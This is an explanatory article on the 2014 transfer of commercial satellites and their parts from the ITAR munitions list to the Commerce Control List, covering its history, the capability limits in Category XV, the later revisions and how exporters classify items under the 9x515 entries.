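# The 2014 transfer of commercial satellites to the Commerce Control List

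## The two US export control lists and the decision to move satellites

In 2014 the United States government moved most commercial satellites and their parts from the list that governs weapons exports to the list that governs exports of civilian technology with military uses. For the fifteen years before that, federal law had treated every American satellite as a munition, even one that only relayed television signals.

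An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most American exports do not need one. When a license is required, the exporter applies before shipping, and officials approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) describes how two departments divide responsibility for export controls. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the "defense articles" and "defense services" on the United States Munitions List (USML). Spacecraft are in Category XV of that list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else. The EAR include the Commerce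 Control List (CCL), which lists the items subject to specific controls. Most are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, and some are less sensitive military goods. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability.

The comparison below draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020).

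| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | DDTC, State Department | BIS, Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | Emergency economic powers from 2001; a permanent statute since 2018 |
| When an exporter needs a license | For nearly every listed item, to nearly every country | Depends on the item, the destination, the use and the user |
| Registration | Manufacturers, exporters and brokers register and pay a yearly fee, even in a year without exports | No general requirement |
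| Target for a decision | 60 days, with national security exceptions | 90 days, including disputes between agencies |

### Control by item and control by destination

Under the ITAR, whether an export needs a license usually depends on the article. A munitions-list component needs a license to go to Norway, a close ally, just as it does to go to Nigeria. The few exceptions include a limited exemption for Canada and treaties that exempt certain articles for approved users in Britain and Australia. Destination still matters when the State Department reviews an application, because the department bars or restricts sales to countries under an arms embargo.

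Under the EAR, license requirements depend on the destination country as well as the item. An exporter checks the reasons for control in an item's entry against the destination, since a reason that requires a license for one country may not require one for another. The regulations also contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions. An exporter can therefore be free to ship an item to one country without an application, need a case-by-case review to ship it to a second, and be barred from shipping it to a third.

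The difference comes from the purpose of each system. The Arms Export Control Act governs weapons, which the United States sells to friendly governments for purposes such as self-defense. Under the act, the State Department must notify Congress before it licenses a commercial sale of defense articles worth $50 million or more, according to *China* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service history of satellite exports. A large communications satellite costs well over that amount. China, for example, signed a $200 million contract for one in 1997. Dual-use controls, by contrast, deal with ordinary trade and restrict only the part of it that carries a risk.

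The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its own version of the distinction in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), after a commenter complained that most satellite companies would still pay State's fees because at least one of their products would stay on the munitions list. BIS replied that Category XV was for items that warrant "essentially worldwide controls with few exceptions", while the EAR could treat less sensitive items differently "to different destinations under different circumstances". The burden of the ITAR thus came more from how often a company needed a license than from how long each one took. According to Kan, congressional auditors found in June 2001 that the two departments reviewed applications at similar speeds.

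### Controls that outlast the first shipment

Both systems still apply to an item after it has left the United States. A re-export, or transfer from one foreign country to another, can need American permission just as the first shipment did. BIS applied its 2014 rule to every item under its authority, wherever the item was and whenever it had left.

Satellites fit this scheme awkwardly because they don't end up in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore counts it as a re-export when a satellite's registration or operational control passes from a party resident in one country to a party resident in another. For licensing purposes, the country that launches a spacecraft and the country that will control it in orbit are both destinations. The bureau conceded that nobody had applied the registration rule since 1999 and that the rule would need refining as new business patterns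 appeared.

Under what exporters call the see-through rule, the ITAR continue to control a munitions-list part after a manufacturer builds it into a larger product, however small its share of the whole. A European satellite with one such American part needed State Department approval before its maker could sell it to anyone. This gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts, and the US industry blamed the rule for lost sales. The EAR normally apply a de minimis rule instead, which exempts a foreign product from American re-export rules if controlled US content makes up no more than a set share of its value. That share is usually 25 percent, but it is zero for some destinations.

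Under the see-through rule, a single munitions-list antenna or lens would have brought an otherwise civilian satellite back under the ITAR, undoing much of the 2014 transfer. After two commenters raised this problem, the departments wrote an exception, which a law-firm note, *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* (2014), calls a "notable departure". A spacecraft on the Commerce list stays there even if it contains munitions-list parts, unless it takes on the characteristics of a spacecraft that Category XV reserves for State. A munitions-list primary or secondary payload changes the satellite's status, but a munitions-list hosted payload, an instrument carried on another owner's satellite, does not. Munitions-list parts shipped on their own still fall under the ITAR.

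An American engineer who gives controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in California may need an export license, as though the data had gone abroad. Under the EAR, this is a "deemed export". One commenter asked BIS for an exception so that amateur radio enthusiasts could exchange satellite designs with citizens of allied countries. BIS refused, saying that the security concern did not depend on whether the exchange was commercial. The EAR does not cover information that is already publicly available.

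For years the Commerce and State departments used different rules to determine a person's nationality. According to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce looked at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while State also considered country of birth, a practice it had dropped by 2015.

The ITAR also control "defense services", meaning assistance to foreigners. Because of two explosions in China, help with joining a satellite to its rocket, or with finding out why a launch failed, remained a defense service after 2014, even if the satellite had moved to Commerce and no technical data was transferred.

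### How satellites became munitions

In October 1992 the State Department gave the Commerce Department control over exports of commercial communications satellites that lacked certain sensitive features. President Clinton moved the rest to Commerce in 1996, although his Secretary of State had earlier objected. The change took effect that November.

In the two years before that change, two Chinese rockets blew up carrying American-built satellites. After the first failure, in January 1995, the manufacturer Hughes investigated the cause and shared its findings with China. A Commerce licensing officer alone approved their release. Kan writes that the Pentagon later concluded that this help was a defense service under State's authority and that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they modeled the forces on a rocket in flight. After the second failure, in February 1996, a review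 committee led by Loral, another manufacturer, gave its report to Chinese officials before consulting the State Department.

The benefit to China's missiles is less clear. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, but it concluded that the information could help improve present and future ones. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in 2003.

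Long before the settlements, Congress moved all satellites and "related items", such as fuel, test equipment and replacement parts, to the munitions list. Section 1513 of the 1999 defense act (*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*) made the change effective March 15, 1999. Section 1514 required Pentagon monitors at foreign launches and State Department licenses for crash investigations, but exempted launches in or by NATO members and other major allies.

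Putting State in charge addressed the Hughes case, in which Commerce had cleared the report by itself, better than the Loral case, in which the company had failed to ask State first. Section 1513 also covered a satellite for a British customer as fully as one to be launched in China. It made satellites the only munitions-list items whose controls the President could not adjust, according to the White House's 2012 *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites*.

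That release accompanied a report to Congress on the risks of moving satellites. Section 1261 of the 2013 defense act, which President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, then repealed the 1999 requirement and returned the decision to the President. According to SpaceNews, the President had to notify Congress of each removal and determine that it served national security, and exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism remained effectively banned.

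### The wider reform

Satellites were one part of a much larger project. In August 2009 President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system, which became the Export Control Reform Initiative. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who called the existing arrangement a "byzantine amalgam", proposed replacing it with a single licensing agency, a single control list, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. He argued for this on security grounds as much as trade. The first of the guiding principles that Commerce official Kevin Wolf set out in 2011 was that controls should focus on a small core of items that could pose a serious threat. Officials who spend time on routine parts for allies have less time to examine doubtful buyers elsewhere.

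Little of the planned single system came about. Merging the agencies required legislation, and the administration never made a specific proposal for it. The administration instead worked on rewriting the munitions list, as the Congressional Research Service describes. The old list relied heavily on general descriptions and on whether a designer had intended an item for military use. Teams led by the Defense Department went through it category by category to produce a "positive" list, which identifies items by objective criteria such as technical limits. Items that didn't meet the criteria could move to Commerce. This shortened the munitions list, but the administration postponed its plan to sort the items on both lists into three tiers of strictness. The President could move items in most categories after notifying Congress, but satellites had to wait for section 1261.

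Once that law was in force, the transfer took less than two years:

- **May 24, 2013.** State and Commerce published paired proposed rules. BIS received 38 public comments by the July 8 deadline, and twenty commenters expressed overall support.
- **May 13, 2014.** Both departments issued interim final rules, a form that takes effect while the agency goes on collecting comments. They chose it because they had not settled where to draw the line for satellites that photograph the Earth.
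- **June 27, 2014.** Radiation-hardened circuits, chips that can survive in space, moved to Commerce. Commenters had asked for a shorter wait for these than for satellites.
- **November 10, 2014.** The remaining changes took effect, including those for communications satellites. BIS had allowed about six months for companies to reclassify their products and update their compliance systems.

The State Department revised its satellite rules again on January 10, 2017, making several changes that industry had requested, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce.

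In *Export control reform (almost) reaches the finish line*, written in May 2014, Foust judged that the industry had largely won the fight, though it did not get everything it wanted. Communications satellites without classified components, some remote sensing satellites and most of their parts moved to Commerce but remained under export control. Two commenters had asked for lighter treatment of purely commercial items. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, reasoning that any satellite gives its owner a platform with global reach that could carry a different payload, and that the technology in a commercial satellite is most of what a country needs to establish a presence in space. Most of the hardware in the new Commerce entries still needed a license for almost every destination unless an exception applied, but Commerce could now write such exceptions for allies while continuing to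 refuse licenses to others.

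## Choosing which spacecraft stay on the munitions list

Congress asked for a study of the risks before it restored the President's power to take satellites off the munitions list. Section 1248 of the defense act for 2010 required the Secretaries of Defense and State to assess how removing satellites and their parts from the list could endanger national security, name candidates for removal and propose safeguards. The two departments sent Congress an interim report in May 2011 with a short, cautious list of candidates. Their final report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), usually known as the 1248 report, followed in April 2012 with a longer list.

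### The 1248 report

The departments found three classes of item fit to move to the Commerce Control List:

- communications satellites that contain no classified components;
- remote sensing satellites, which photograph or otherwise measure the Earth, if their performance is below set limits;
- the systems and parts of both kinds of satellite, if they too are below set limits.

The departments judged that a country with little experience in space could use these items to set up basic military communications, gather its first images from orbit or jam other satellites. The recommendation was therefore conditional on Commerce requiring licenses for the items and refusing them to countries under an arms embargo.

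The case for moving commercial satellites off the munitions list rested largely on the fact that other countries sold equivalent satellites under lighter rules. The United States was the only space-faring nation that treated every commercial satellite as a munition, and withholding American parts did not stop a buyer from getting a satellite. American officials also lost information, because a buyer who avoided American parts did not have to tell them what it was building.

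Licensing records supported the same conclusion. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licenses for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and 4 percent with conditions, and denied or returned 0.3 percent. Companies had chosen to file these applications, all for trusted countries, so the figures are better evidence of wasted effort than of low risk.

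China had recently tried to buy a complete, working constellation of imaging satellites from Europe, but American re-export rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained munitions-list technology. The departments wrote that this technology would stay on the list. The attempted purchase helps explain why remote sensing satellites had to meet numerical limits to move to the Commerce list, while unclassified communications satellites could move as a class.

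Officials from Defense, State, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies first asked whether an item was specially designed for a military or intelligence purpose, and whether its users were mostly or only governments and militaries. Neither answer was decisive on its own. The team then weighed how much military or intelligence advantage the item gave against who else could supply it. The strongest candidates for the munitions list gave a "critical" advantage and came almost exclusively from the United States. Next came items that gave a "substantial" advantage and came almost exclusively from countries in the multilateral control arrangements. The team also considered whether an item would help another country make or improve such items itself.

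Finally, the team turned these judgments into a positive list, which the Departments of Defense and State described as a "bright line" because a spacecraft that matches none of its descriptions moves to Commerce. Under the old controls, a solar panel sized for a television satellite needed almost the same licenses as a military imaging satellite. Because the descriptions had to be public, the guidelines called for a lower published limit whenever the real technical limit was classified, so some limits may be stricter than the underlying concern required.

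The report included a draft of the new Category XV, with most of the numbers that took effect in 2014.

Some in Congress thought the plan too loose. Representative Mike Turner, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for strategic forces, objected in *Turner Statement on Release of 1248 Report* (2012) that the administration wanted "blanket authority" to relax the controls, and he stressed the danger of diversion to foreign missile and anti-satellite programs. The draft limits were not binding, since a President who regained the authority could later move more than the three classes. The State Department responded in its 2014 rule that, although the administration had sought authority over all spacecraft, only the three classes were then suitable for the Commerce list.

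### Capability decides, not commercial use

In comments on the 2013 proposal, several companies asked the State Department to release any spacecraft with an established commercial use. State refused. It explained in the 2014 Federal Register rule that it was revising the list "to the greatest extent possible" by what an article can do, regardless of its intended use. State considered capability the better standard for protecting important technology. A commercial satellite that exceeded a capability limit would therefore remain a munition.

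Radio hobbyists build small amateur satellites to relay their signals, and one commenter asked State to remove these satellites and their associated equipment from the munitions list. State declined because the request was based only on the satellites' purpose. The refusal had little effect on most hobbyists, because a simple radio relay has none of the capabilities listed in the new Category XV and so moved to Commerce anyway. An amateur satellite with a large enough telescope would stay on the munitions list.

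The principle has exceptions. One entry covers secondary and hosted payloads based on whether the Defense Department funded their development. Commenters asked State to delete it, but State kept it, excluding payloads whose contracts describe them as meant for both military and civil or commercial use and allowing developers to apply for a case-by-case release. Classified hardware also stays on the list regardless of what it does. Several other entries cover only spacecraft "specially designed" for a task, a test that depends partly on the designer's purpose.

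### The limits in Category XV(a)

Paragraph (a) of Category XV lists the complete spacecraft that remain munitions. The table shows the main entries as the State Department wrote them in May 2014 and as revised in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2017).

| Capability | May 2014 rule | January 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Optical or infrared imaging in fewer than 40 spectral bands | Clear aperture above 0.35 m | Clear aperture above 0.50 m |
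| Hyperspectral imaging (40 bands or more), visible to short-wave infrared | Ground sample distance under 30 m | Unchanged |
| Radar sensing | All, except with a center frequency of 1 to 10 GHz and a bandwidth under 300 MHz | Unchanged |
| Tracking | Autonomous, real-time tracking of ground, airborne, missile or space objects | Moving objects only, excluding celestial bodies |
| Signals intelligence | All spacecraft that conduct it | Unchanged |
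| Navigation | All spacecraft that provide positioning, navigation and timing signals | Unchanged |
| Servicing | Logistics, assembly or servicing in space, with integrated propulsion | Inspection or surveillance of another spacecraft, or servicing by grappling or docking |
| Crewed craft | Spaceflight or human habitation in space, with integrated propulsion | Replaced by an entry for suborbital craft with listed engines, designed for re-entry |
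| Collision avoidance | Not listed | Spacecraft that avoid collisions autonomously |

Other entries cover spacecraft for detecting nuclear explosions, anti-satellite craft, weapons aimed at the ground and anything classified. Another entry covers satellites designed to fly in formation and work as a single "virtual satellite" if the group has a listed capability, so a builder cannot avoid a limit by dividing one large instrument among several small craft.

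The clear aperture is the width of the opening through which a telescope gathers light, and it limits how much detail the telescope can make out. The smallest detail an ideal telescope can separate on the ground is about 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture. From 500 km up, in green light, a 0.35 m aperture can separate objects about 0.96 m apart, and a 0.50 m aperture can separate objects about 0.67 m apart.

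An aperture limit is easy to check, but it doesn't account for altitude. By the same formula, a satellite with a 0.50 m aperture at 300 km can resolve about 0.40 m, while one with a 0.60 m aperture at 500 km can resolve only 0.56 m. The 2017 limit classifies the second satellite as a munition but not the first, even though the first can resolve finer detail.

Hyperspectral sensors split light into many narrow bands, which helps an analyst tell one material from another. The munitions list sets their limit by ground sample distance, the spacing on the ground between neighboring points in an image. At longer infrared wavelengths, the list covers sensors with much coarser spacings, under 200 m in the mid-wave infrared and under 500 m in the long-wave infrared, and it covers those with sufficiently narrow bands at any spacing.

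State reversed the approach for radar satellites, treating every one as a munition unless it meets both conditions for release. Bandwidth limits a radar's resolution roughly as aperture limits a telescope's. The finest detail a radar can separate along its line of sight is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or 0.5 m at 300 MHz.

Comments on the 2012 draft changed its wording more than its numerical limits. The draft covered any spacecraft that could "track" objects, and State added "autonomously" and "real-time" after commenters objected. State also confirmed that Commerce controls satellites that only broadcast corrections to another system's navigation signals. It refused to raise the 0.35 m aperture limit, but promised to review the controls on remote sensing satellites within six months and asked for more comments.

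Commenters asked the State Department to exempt commercial refueling and repair in orbit from the entry on satellite servicing. State answered that the technology was at too early a stage for the control to have any commercial effect. It narrowed the entry to spacecraft with integrated propulsion beyond what they need for pointing and station-keeping, meaning spacecraft that can travel to another satellite.

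### Why launch vehicles and crewed craft stayed

New space companies had also asked State to release technology that would help their industry grow. State called that a laudable goal but kept rockets in Category IV of the munitions list. Reaching orbit, or even flying a suborbital path, requires equipment in Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles. Members restrict that category most tightly. A rocket that can carry a satellite can also carry a warhead, and no measurement separates the two uses the way aperture does for telescopes.

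State had the same problem with smaller items. Four commenters later asked it to distinguish the mechanisms that release satellites from those in missiles. In 2024 the department replied that it had found no clear technical difference, and that removing the equipment from the munitions list solely because it had civilian uses would harm national security.

State had a different concern about crewed spacecraft. It wrote in the Federal Register that a craft with people aboard and its own propulsion could be used to target weapons from space. However, it lifted controls on much of what passengers need. Neither set of regulations covers training a tourist to put on a pressure suit, use the hatches or follow emergency procedures.

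In 2017 the State Department dropped the broad entry for crewed spacecraft. Two commenters had worried that the word "spaceflight" in the entry could cover ordinary satellites. State had already removed the word in a clean-up rule in November 2014, and its new text covered only certain suborbital craft. Spacecraft that dock solely through NASA's standard docking system also moved to Commerce, although the new servicing entry would otherwise have covered them.

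### Payloads and the see-through rule

A satellite consists of a bus, which supplies power, pointing and communications, and a payload, which performs the satellite's mission. The 2014 exception to the see-through rule depends on how the payload was placed on the satellite.

State defines three kinds of payload. A primary payload is equipment designed from the outset to carry out the satellite's main mission. A secondary payload is also designed from the outset as a fully integrated part of the satellite's missions, though it may operate separately. A hosted payload uses spare room, weight or power for an additional, independent mission. It does not determine how the owner operates the satellite, and it could not fly as a spacecraft on its own.

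A satellite that performs a function in paragraph (a) is a munition unless a hosted payload performs that function. If a company builds a television satellite and rents spare space on it to a government for a missile-tracking sensor, the company can still export the satellite under Commerce's rules, although exporting the sensor separately requires a State license. If the company had designed the satellite for both missions from the start, the whole satellite would fall under the ITAR.

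The arrangement has a practical purpose. Militaries had begun to put instruments on commercial satellites, and the owners would have had reason to refuse them if one instrument changed the export rules for the whole satellite. But the arrangement fits poorly with the capability principle, because the same sensor on the same satellite can lead to opposite classifications depending on when the designers decided to include it.

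Ordinary parts get similar treatment. Paragraph (e) lists parts that are munitions by themselves, such as spacecraft antennas more than 25 m across. Once a manufacturer builds one into a Commerce satellite, the part comes under Commerce's rules, like the satellite itself. State cited this rule when it declined to raise the antenna limit to 35 m. The rule helps a foreign customer who buys a finished satellite more than one who wants to buy the antenna and build the rest.

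### The 2017 revision

The State Department had promised to carry out the review within six months, but it took much longer. On January 10, 2017, 32 months after the first rule, the department published a rule that raised the aperture limit from 0.35 m to 0.50 m. Three commenters had asked for a limit of up to 1.1 m to reflect the commercial market for satellite images. By the formula above, a 1.1 m aperture can resolve details about 0.31 m across from 500 km, less than half the size of the smallest details a 0.50 m aperture can resolve.

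State acknowledged that the technology was changing and said that 0.50 m was the point at which the technology gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. The notice contains no comparison with foreign satellites to support the figure, even though availability abroad was one of the tests in the 1248 report and the companies based their request on the market.

Under the 2014 rule, a satellite that photographed farmland in four color bands for a commercial customer would be a munition if it had a 0.45 m telescope, because any aperture over 0.35 m put it on the list regardless of its subject or customer. From 500 km, such a satellite can resolve details about 0.75 m across. A revision that took effect on January 15, 2017 raised the aperture limit above 0.45 m, so the same satellite would no longer exceed it.

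The exporter still has to check the other entries before treating the satellite as a Commerce item. If the satellite steers itself out of the way of debris without instructions from the ground, the new entry for autonomous collision avoidance keeps it on the munitions list. Classified hardware would also keep it there, as would software that detects and follows moving vehicles in real time. If none of these applies, the satellite moves to the Commerce Control List.

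The satellite's mirror needs a separate check if it is exported on its own. Under the 2017 rule, a plain mirror is a munition only above 0.50 m, but one that can change its shape to sharpen the image is a munition above 0.35 m. An American company could export this satellite under Commerce's rules with an adjustable 0.45 m mirror installed, but would need a State license to export a spare mirror.

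State moved the James Webb Space Telescope to the Commerce Control List by name. Astronomical telescopes need large mirrors, and the munitions list's aperture limit applies whether a telescope points at the Earth or away from it. State added notes that exempted only this spacecraft and its primary and secondary payloads. Other listed parts of the telescope stayed on the munitions list when they were shipped separately.

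### The 2019 request and the 2024 proposals

State reopened the question on March 8, 2019, by asking for public comments on Categories IV and XV. Twenty-five parties recommended changes, seven of them to the remote sensing limits. The effort then stalled. In December 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris convened the National Space Council, and the two departments were told to review their space controls. State replied to the 2019 comments on October 23, 2024, in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024).

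Several changes would narrow the munitions list. State would:

- measure optical sensors by light-collecting area instead of aperture, because not all of them are round;
- lower the hyperspectral limit from 30 m to 20 m, releasing sensors between the two;
- raise the radar bandwidth limit from 300 to 500 MHz, which corresponds to detail of about 0.3 m;
- restrict the tracking entry to missiles, launch vehicles and their payloads, on the ground that following ground vehicles and aircraft from orbit no longer gives a critical advantage;
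- delete the collision-avoidance entry it had added in 2017.

The last of these shows how quickly a capability can become common. State agreed with a commenter who had argued, in response to the 2019 request, that nearly every spacecraft would need to avoid collisions by itself once companies had launched large constellations.

Other changes would tighten the list. State would add spacecraft that can seize or dock with a craft not built to cooperate, assemble other munitions-list articles in orbit, or quickly deploy several satellites into different orbits. It would also count together all sensors on a satellite that do the same job. Two round 0.45 m telescopes have a combined area of about 0.32 square meters, compared with 0.20 for a single 0.50 m opening. A satellite carrying both telescopes could therefore face stricter treatment than it does under the aperture limit, which is based on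 width.

State chose to keep several items on the list and waive the license requirement in some cases. Commenters had asked it to remove telescopes that point away from the Earth and suborbital vehicles for tourists. State answered that telescopes use much the same technology whichever way they point, and that removing the tourist vehicles from the list would remove their technical data too. It instead proposed exemptions for certain research, tourism and NASA programs, and another for some services that use satellites to locate ships' automated broadcasts, distress signals or mobile phones.

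The hosted-payload note, a rule about which list applies, would also become an exemption. An exemption waives the license requirement but leaves the item under the ITAR, with conditions such as the ban on proscribed destinations.

Commerce published a matching proposal, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, for controlling the items that State released. The proposal included a new license exception for commercial space activities. Two other Commerce rules from the same month eased licensing for allies and took effect without waiting for State.

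Industry criticized State's proposal as too restrictive. Sean Wilson, a former White House director of international space policy who now runs his own company, summarizes the complaint in *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He says the limits looked arbitrary and ignored what foreign companies already sell, particularly in radar, radio-frequency and infrared sensing. In his view, they would restrict only American firms, while competitors advertised "ITAR-free" products. He also argues that Washington for decades read its missile commitments too strictly, treating a presumption against some exports as a flat refusal, even for close allies.

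State had invited part of this criticism by asking companies, in its notice, for evidence of industry standards for radar bandwidth and of what foreign suppliers offered. The request gave companies a chance to correct the 500 MHz radar limit, but it also suggests that State chose that limit without fully knowing the market.

Neither proposal appears to have become final as of early December 2026, which leaves the 2017 limits in force. Wilson, writing after August 20, 2026, was still waiting for the new rules. Two other actions that year could be mistaken for those rules. In June, BIS sent a space rule to the White House budget office for review, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) identifies it as the successor to one of the 2024 rules already in effect. On September 18, State issued two ITAR rules; according to CM Trade Law, they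 dealt with underwater vehicles and with countries subject to a policy of denial.

*The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), issued by the White House on August 20, 2026, gives State and Commerce 120 days, until December 18, to update export controls "as appropriate" and tells them to do so again every two years. The order concerns space transportation and sales to allies and partners, so the departments could satisfy it by changing only the controls on rockets, leaving in place the 0.50 m aperture limit, which is almost ten years old. Even Canada does not yet know where it will stand, as Boucher (2026) reports in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open*.

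## Classifying a satellite, part or circuit under the new entries

An American exporter normally classifies its own products. It compares each product's design and performance with the control lists and records the entry that describes it. It needs that entry to work out which destinations require a license. An exporter may export without a required license if it classifies a product too low, and it spends time on unnecessary applications if it classifies the product too high.

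The 2014 Commerce rule created four spacecraft entries, which BIS calls the 9x515 entries. ECCN 9A515 covers hardware, 9B515 covers test and production equipment, and 9D515 covers software. ECCN 9E515 covers technology, which in export law means know-how, such as drawings, manufacturing instructions and technical advice.

### The order of review

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to go through the lists in a fixed order:

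1. Check the munitions list. If any category describes the item, the ITAR apply and the search ends.
2. Check the paragraphs of the 9x515 entries that describe particular items, along with those of the "600 series", a group of entries for military items that also moved from the munitions list to Commerce.
3. Check the catch-all paragraphs of the same entries, which cover unnamed parts made for a controlled item.
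4. Check the rest of the Commerce Control List.

If the EAR cover an item but no entry describes it, the exporter designates it EAR99, a residual class that needs no license for most destinations.

The order in which an exporter checks the entries matters because they overlap. A hardened circuit for a satellite can match both 9A515 and 3A001, a general entry for electronic components, and in that case 9A515 takes precedence. An exporter who starts with the electronics section, where a chip would seem to belong, can misclassify the circuit even after reading 3A001 correctly.

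Some satellite parts are classified outside 9x515. Star trackers, which work out a spacecraft's orientation from the positions of stars, mostly fall under their own entries, 7A004 and 7A104. Certain satellite-navigation receivers moved from Category XV to 7A105 in 2014 because BIS did not consider them specific to spacecraft.

BIS meant the new entries to cover only items that had been in Category XV or in one older Commerce paragraph, without raising the controls on products that had never needed a munitions license. A commenter asked it to name each controlled item, as the revised munitions list did, instead of using catch-all phrases. BIS refused because the old Category XV had also used catch-all phrases, and a list of named items would have ended these controls on any item it left out. Much of the vagueness that the reform removed from the munitions list therefore moved to the Commerce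 list.

### Spacecraft and ground equipment

The table gives the paragraphs of 9A515 after the amendments of 2014, 2015 and 2017. Paragraph .c is empty.

| Paragraph | What it covers |
|---|---|
| .a | Spacecraft that neither the munitions list nor entry 9A004 describes |
| .b | Ground control systems and training simulators specially designed for tracking and controlling those spacecraft |
| .d | Electronic circuits that pass five radiation tests |
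| .e | Electronic circuits that pass some of the tests, or pass at lower levels |
| .f | Space suits that work above 55,000 feet |
| .g | Remote sensing components for the more sensitive spacecraft in .a |
| .x | Other parts specially designed for a spacecraft |
| .y | Parts that the agencies have reviewed and judged least sensitive |

Paragraph .a covers communications satellites, the less capable imaging satellites, planetary rovers, interplanetary probes and space habitats. Entry 9A004 covers the International Space Station and, since 2017, the James Webb Space Telescope.

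In 2014 all the spacecraft in .a had a single paragraph. When State raised its aperture limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2017) divided .a into five:

- .a.1, for optical imaging satellites with a clear aperture above 0.35 m and up to 0.50 m;
- .a.2, for satellites that sense infrared light beyond the near infrared;
- .a.3, for radar satellites with a center frequency from 1 GHz to just under 10 GHz and a bandwidth from 100 MHz to just under 300 MHz;
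- .a.4, for craft that service, supply or assemble other spacecraft;
- .a.5, for everything else.

BIS made the division so that it could put stricter license requirements on the first four groups without affecting ordinary satellites in .a.5. It created .g for the same reason, because the mirrors, optical benches and payloads of the more sensitive satellites would otherwise have fallen into .x with far less important parts. BIS expected these changes to bring in only 10 to 20 more license applications a year.

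The radar satellites in .a.3 were probably not newly released from the munitions list, although the rule presented all the spacecraft in .a.1 through .a.4 that way. State did not change its radar limit in 2017, and satellites in the .a.3 range had been eligible for the Commerce list since 2014, so the new paragraph tightened their treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) still used the same paragraph numbers when it eased licensing of these items for three close allies.

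A satellite in .a can contain munitions-list parts and stay under Commerce's rules. In 2017 BIS added a warning that removing one of these parts from the spacecraft counts as a retransfer under the ITAR and needs State's approval. Sharing technical data about the part also needs State's approval. An exporter must therefore keep a record of the munitions-list parts even after classifying the whole satellite correctly.

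### Radiation-hardened circuits

Radiation in space damages electronics gradually, and a single particle can also disrupt them instantly if it strikes a sensitive spot. Manufacturers harden circuits against both effects. For gradual damage, the rules use the radiation dose absorbed by silicon, measured in rads.

A circuit belongs in 9A515.d only if its maker rates, certifies or otherwise describes it as meeting all five of these limits:

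- a total dose of 500,000 rads;
- a dose rate of 500 million rads per second before the circuit is upset;
- a neutron dose of 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimeter;
- no more than 10⁻¹⁰ uncorrected errors per bit per day in geosynchronous orbit, the high orbit that many communications satellites use;
- no more than 10⁻³ uncorrected errors per part after exposure to 10 million high-energy protons per square centimeter.

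The dose-rate and neutron limits correspond to conditions near a nuclear explosion, and the two error limits correspond to the particles a satellite encounters in orbit. A circuit that meets all five limits can therefore serve in a nuclear-armed missile as well as in a spacecraft. To fall under the entry, the circuit must also be specially designed for a munitions-list article, a 600 series item or an item in 9A515.

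In its 2014 form, paragraph .e covered less hardened circuits that could withstand a total radiation dose of at least 100,000 rads but less than 500,000. They also had to be immune to latch-up, in which a particle strike leaves a circuit stuck in a high-current state that can destroy it, or to similar failures. This immunity had to hold against particles that deposit energy at a rate of at least 80 MeV·cm²/mg, a severe level. BIS controlled these circuits less strictly than most of 9A515 because they raised smaller security concerns.

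Some circuits fell under neither paragraph. A circuit rated at 600,000 rads exceeded the dose limit in .e, and if it failed any of the other four tests, it did not qualify for .d either. Paragraph .x excludes circuits, so it did not apply. BIS had said in 2014 that 3A001 would cover a circuit that passed the first three tests but failed the two error tests. Some of the other circuits left out of .d and .e dropped to EAR99. A satellite circuit rated at 300,000 rads could therefore face tighter controls than one rated at 600,000.

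Exporters asked whether BIS had meant this. In a correction published in the Federal Register (2015), BIS admitted a mistake in the wording and added paragraph .e.2. It covers any circuit rated for a total dose of 500,000 rads or more that .d does not describe, if the circuit is specially designed for a Category XV or 9A515 item. The older range of 100,000 to 500,000 rads, with its particle test, became .e.1. BIS also added discrete electronic components, such as single transistors, to both .d and .e, though it said it had already been classifying them there.

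The gap lasted from June 27, 2014 to July 13, 2015. BIS closed it without notice or a transition period, reasoning that the correction only carried out what it had intended in the 2014 rule. Exporters that had classified their circuits by the published text had to reclassify them that day.

#### Why circuits moved first

Six commenters had asked that the circuits' move to Commerce take effect on the day the 2014 rule was published. Chip technology had advanced so far that manufacturers feared their next purely commercial products would meet the limits in the old Category XV(d). Those products would then have been classified as munitions, and their makers would have had to register with the State Department and obtain ITAR licenses to develop them.

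State and Commerce moved the circuits after 45 days, the shortest period the law allowed for a major rule, and everything else after 180 days.

9A515.d uses nearly the same five tests as the old munitions paragraph, so moving circuits to the Commerce list would not by itself have solved the chip makers' problem. Ordinary commercial chips stay out of 9A515.d because a circuit must also be specially designed for a controlled item. A processor developed for general use does not fall under the paragraph just because it turns out to resist radiation well.

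### Parts and the meaning of "specially designed"

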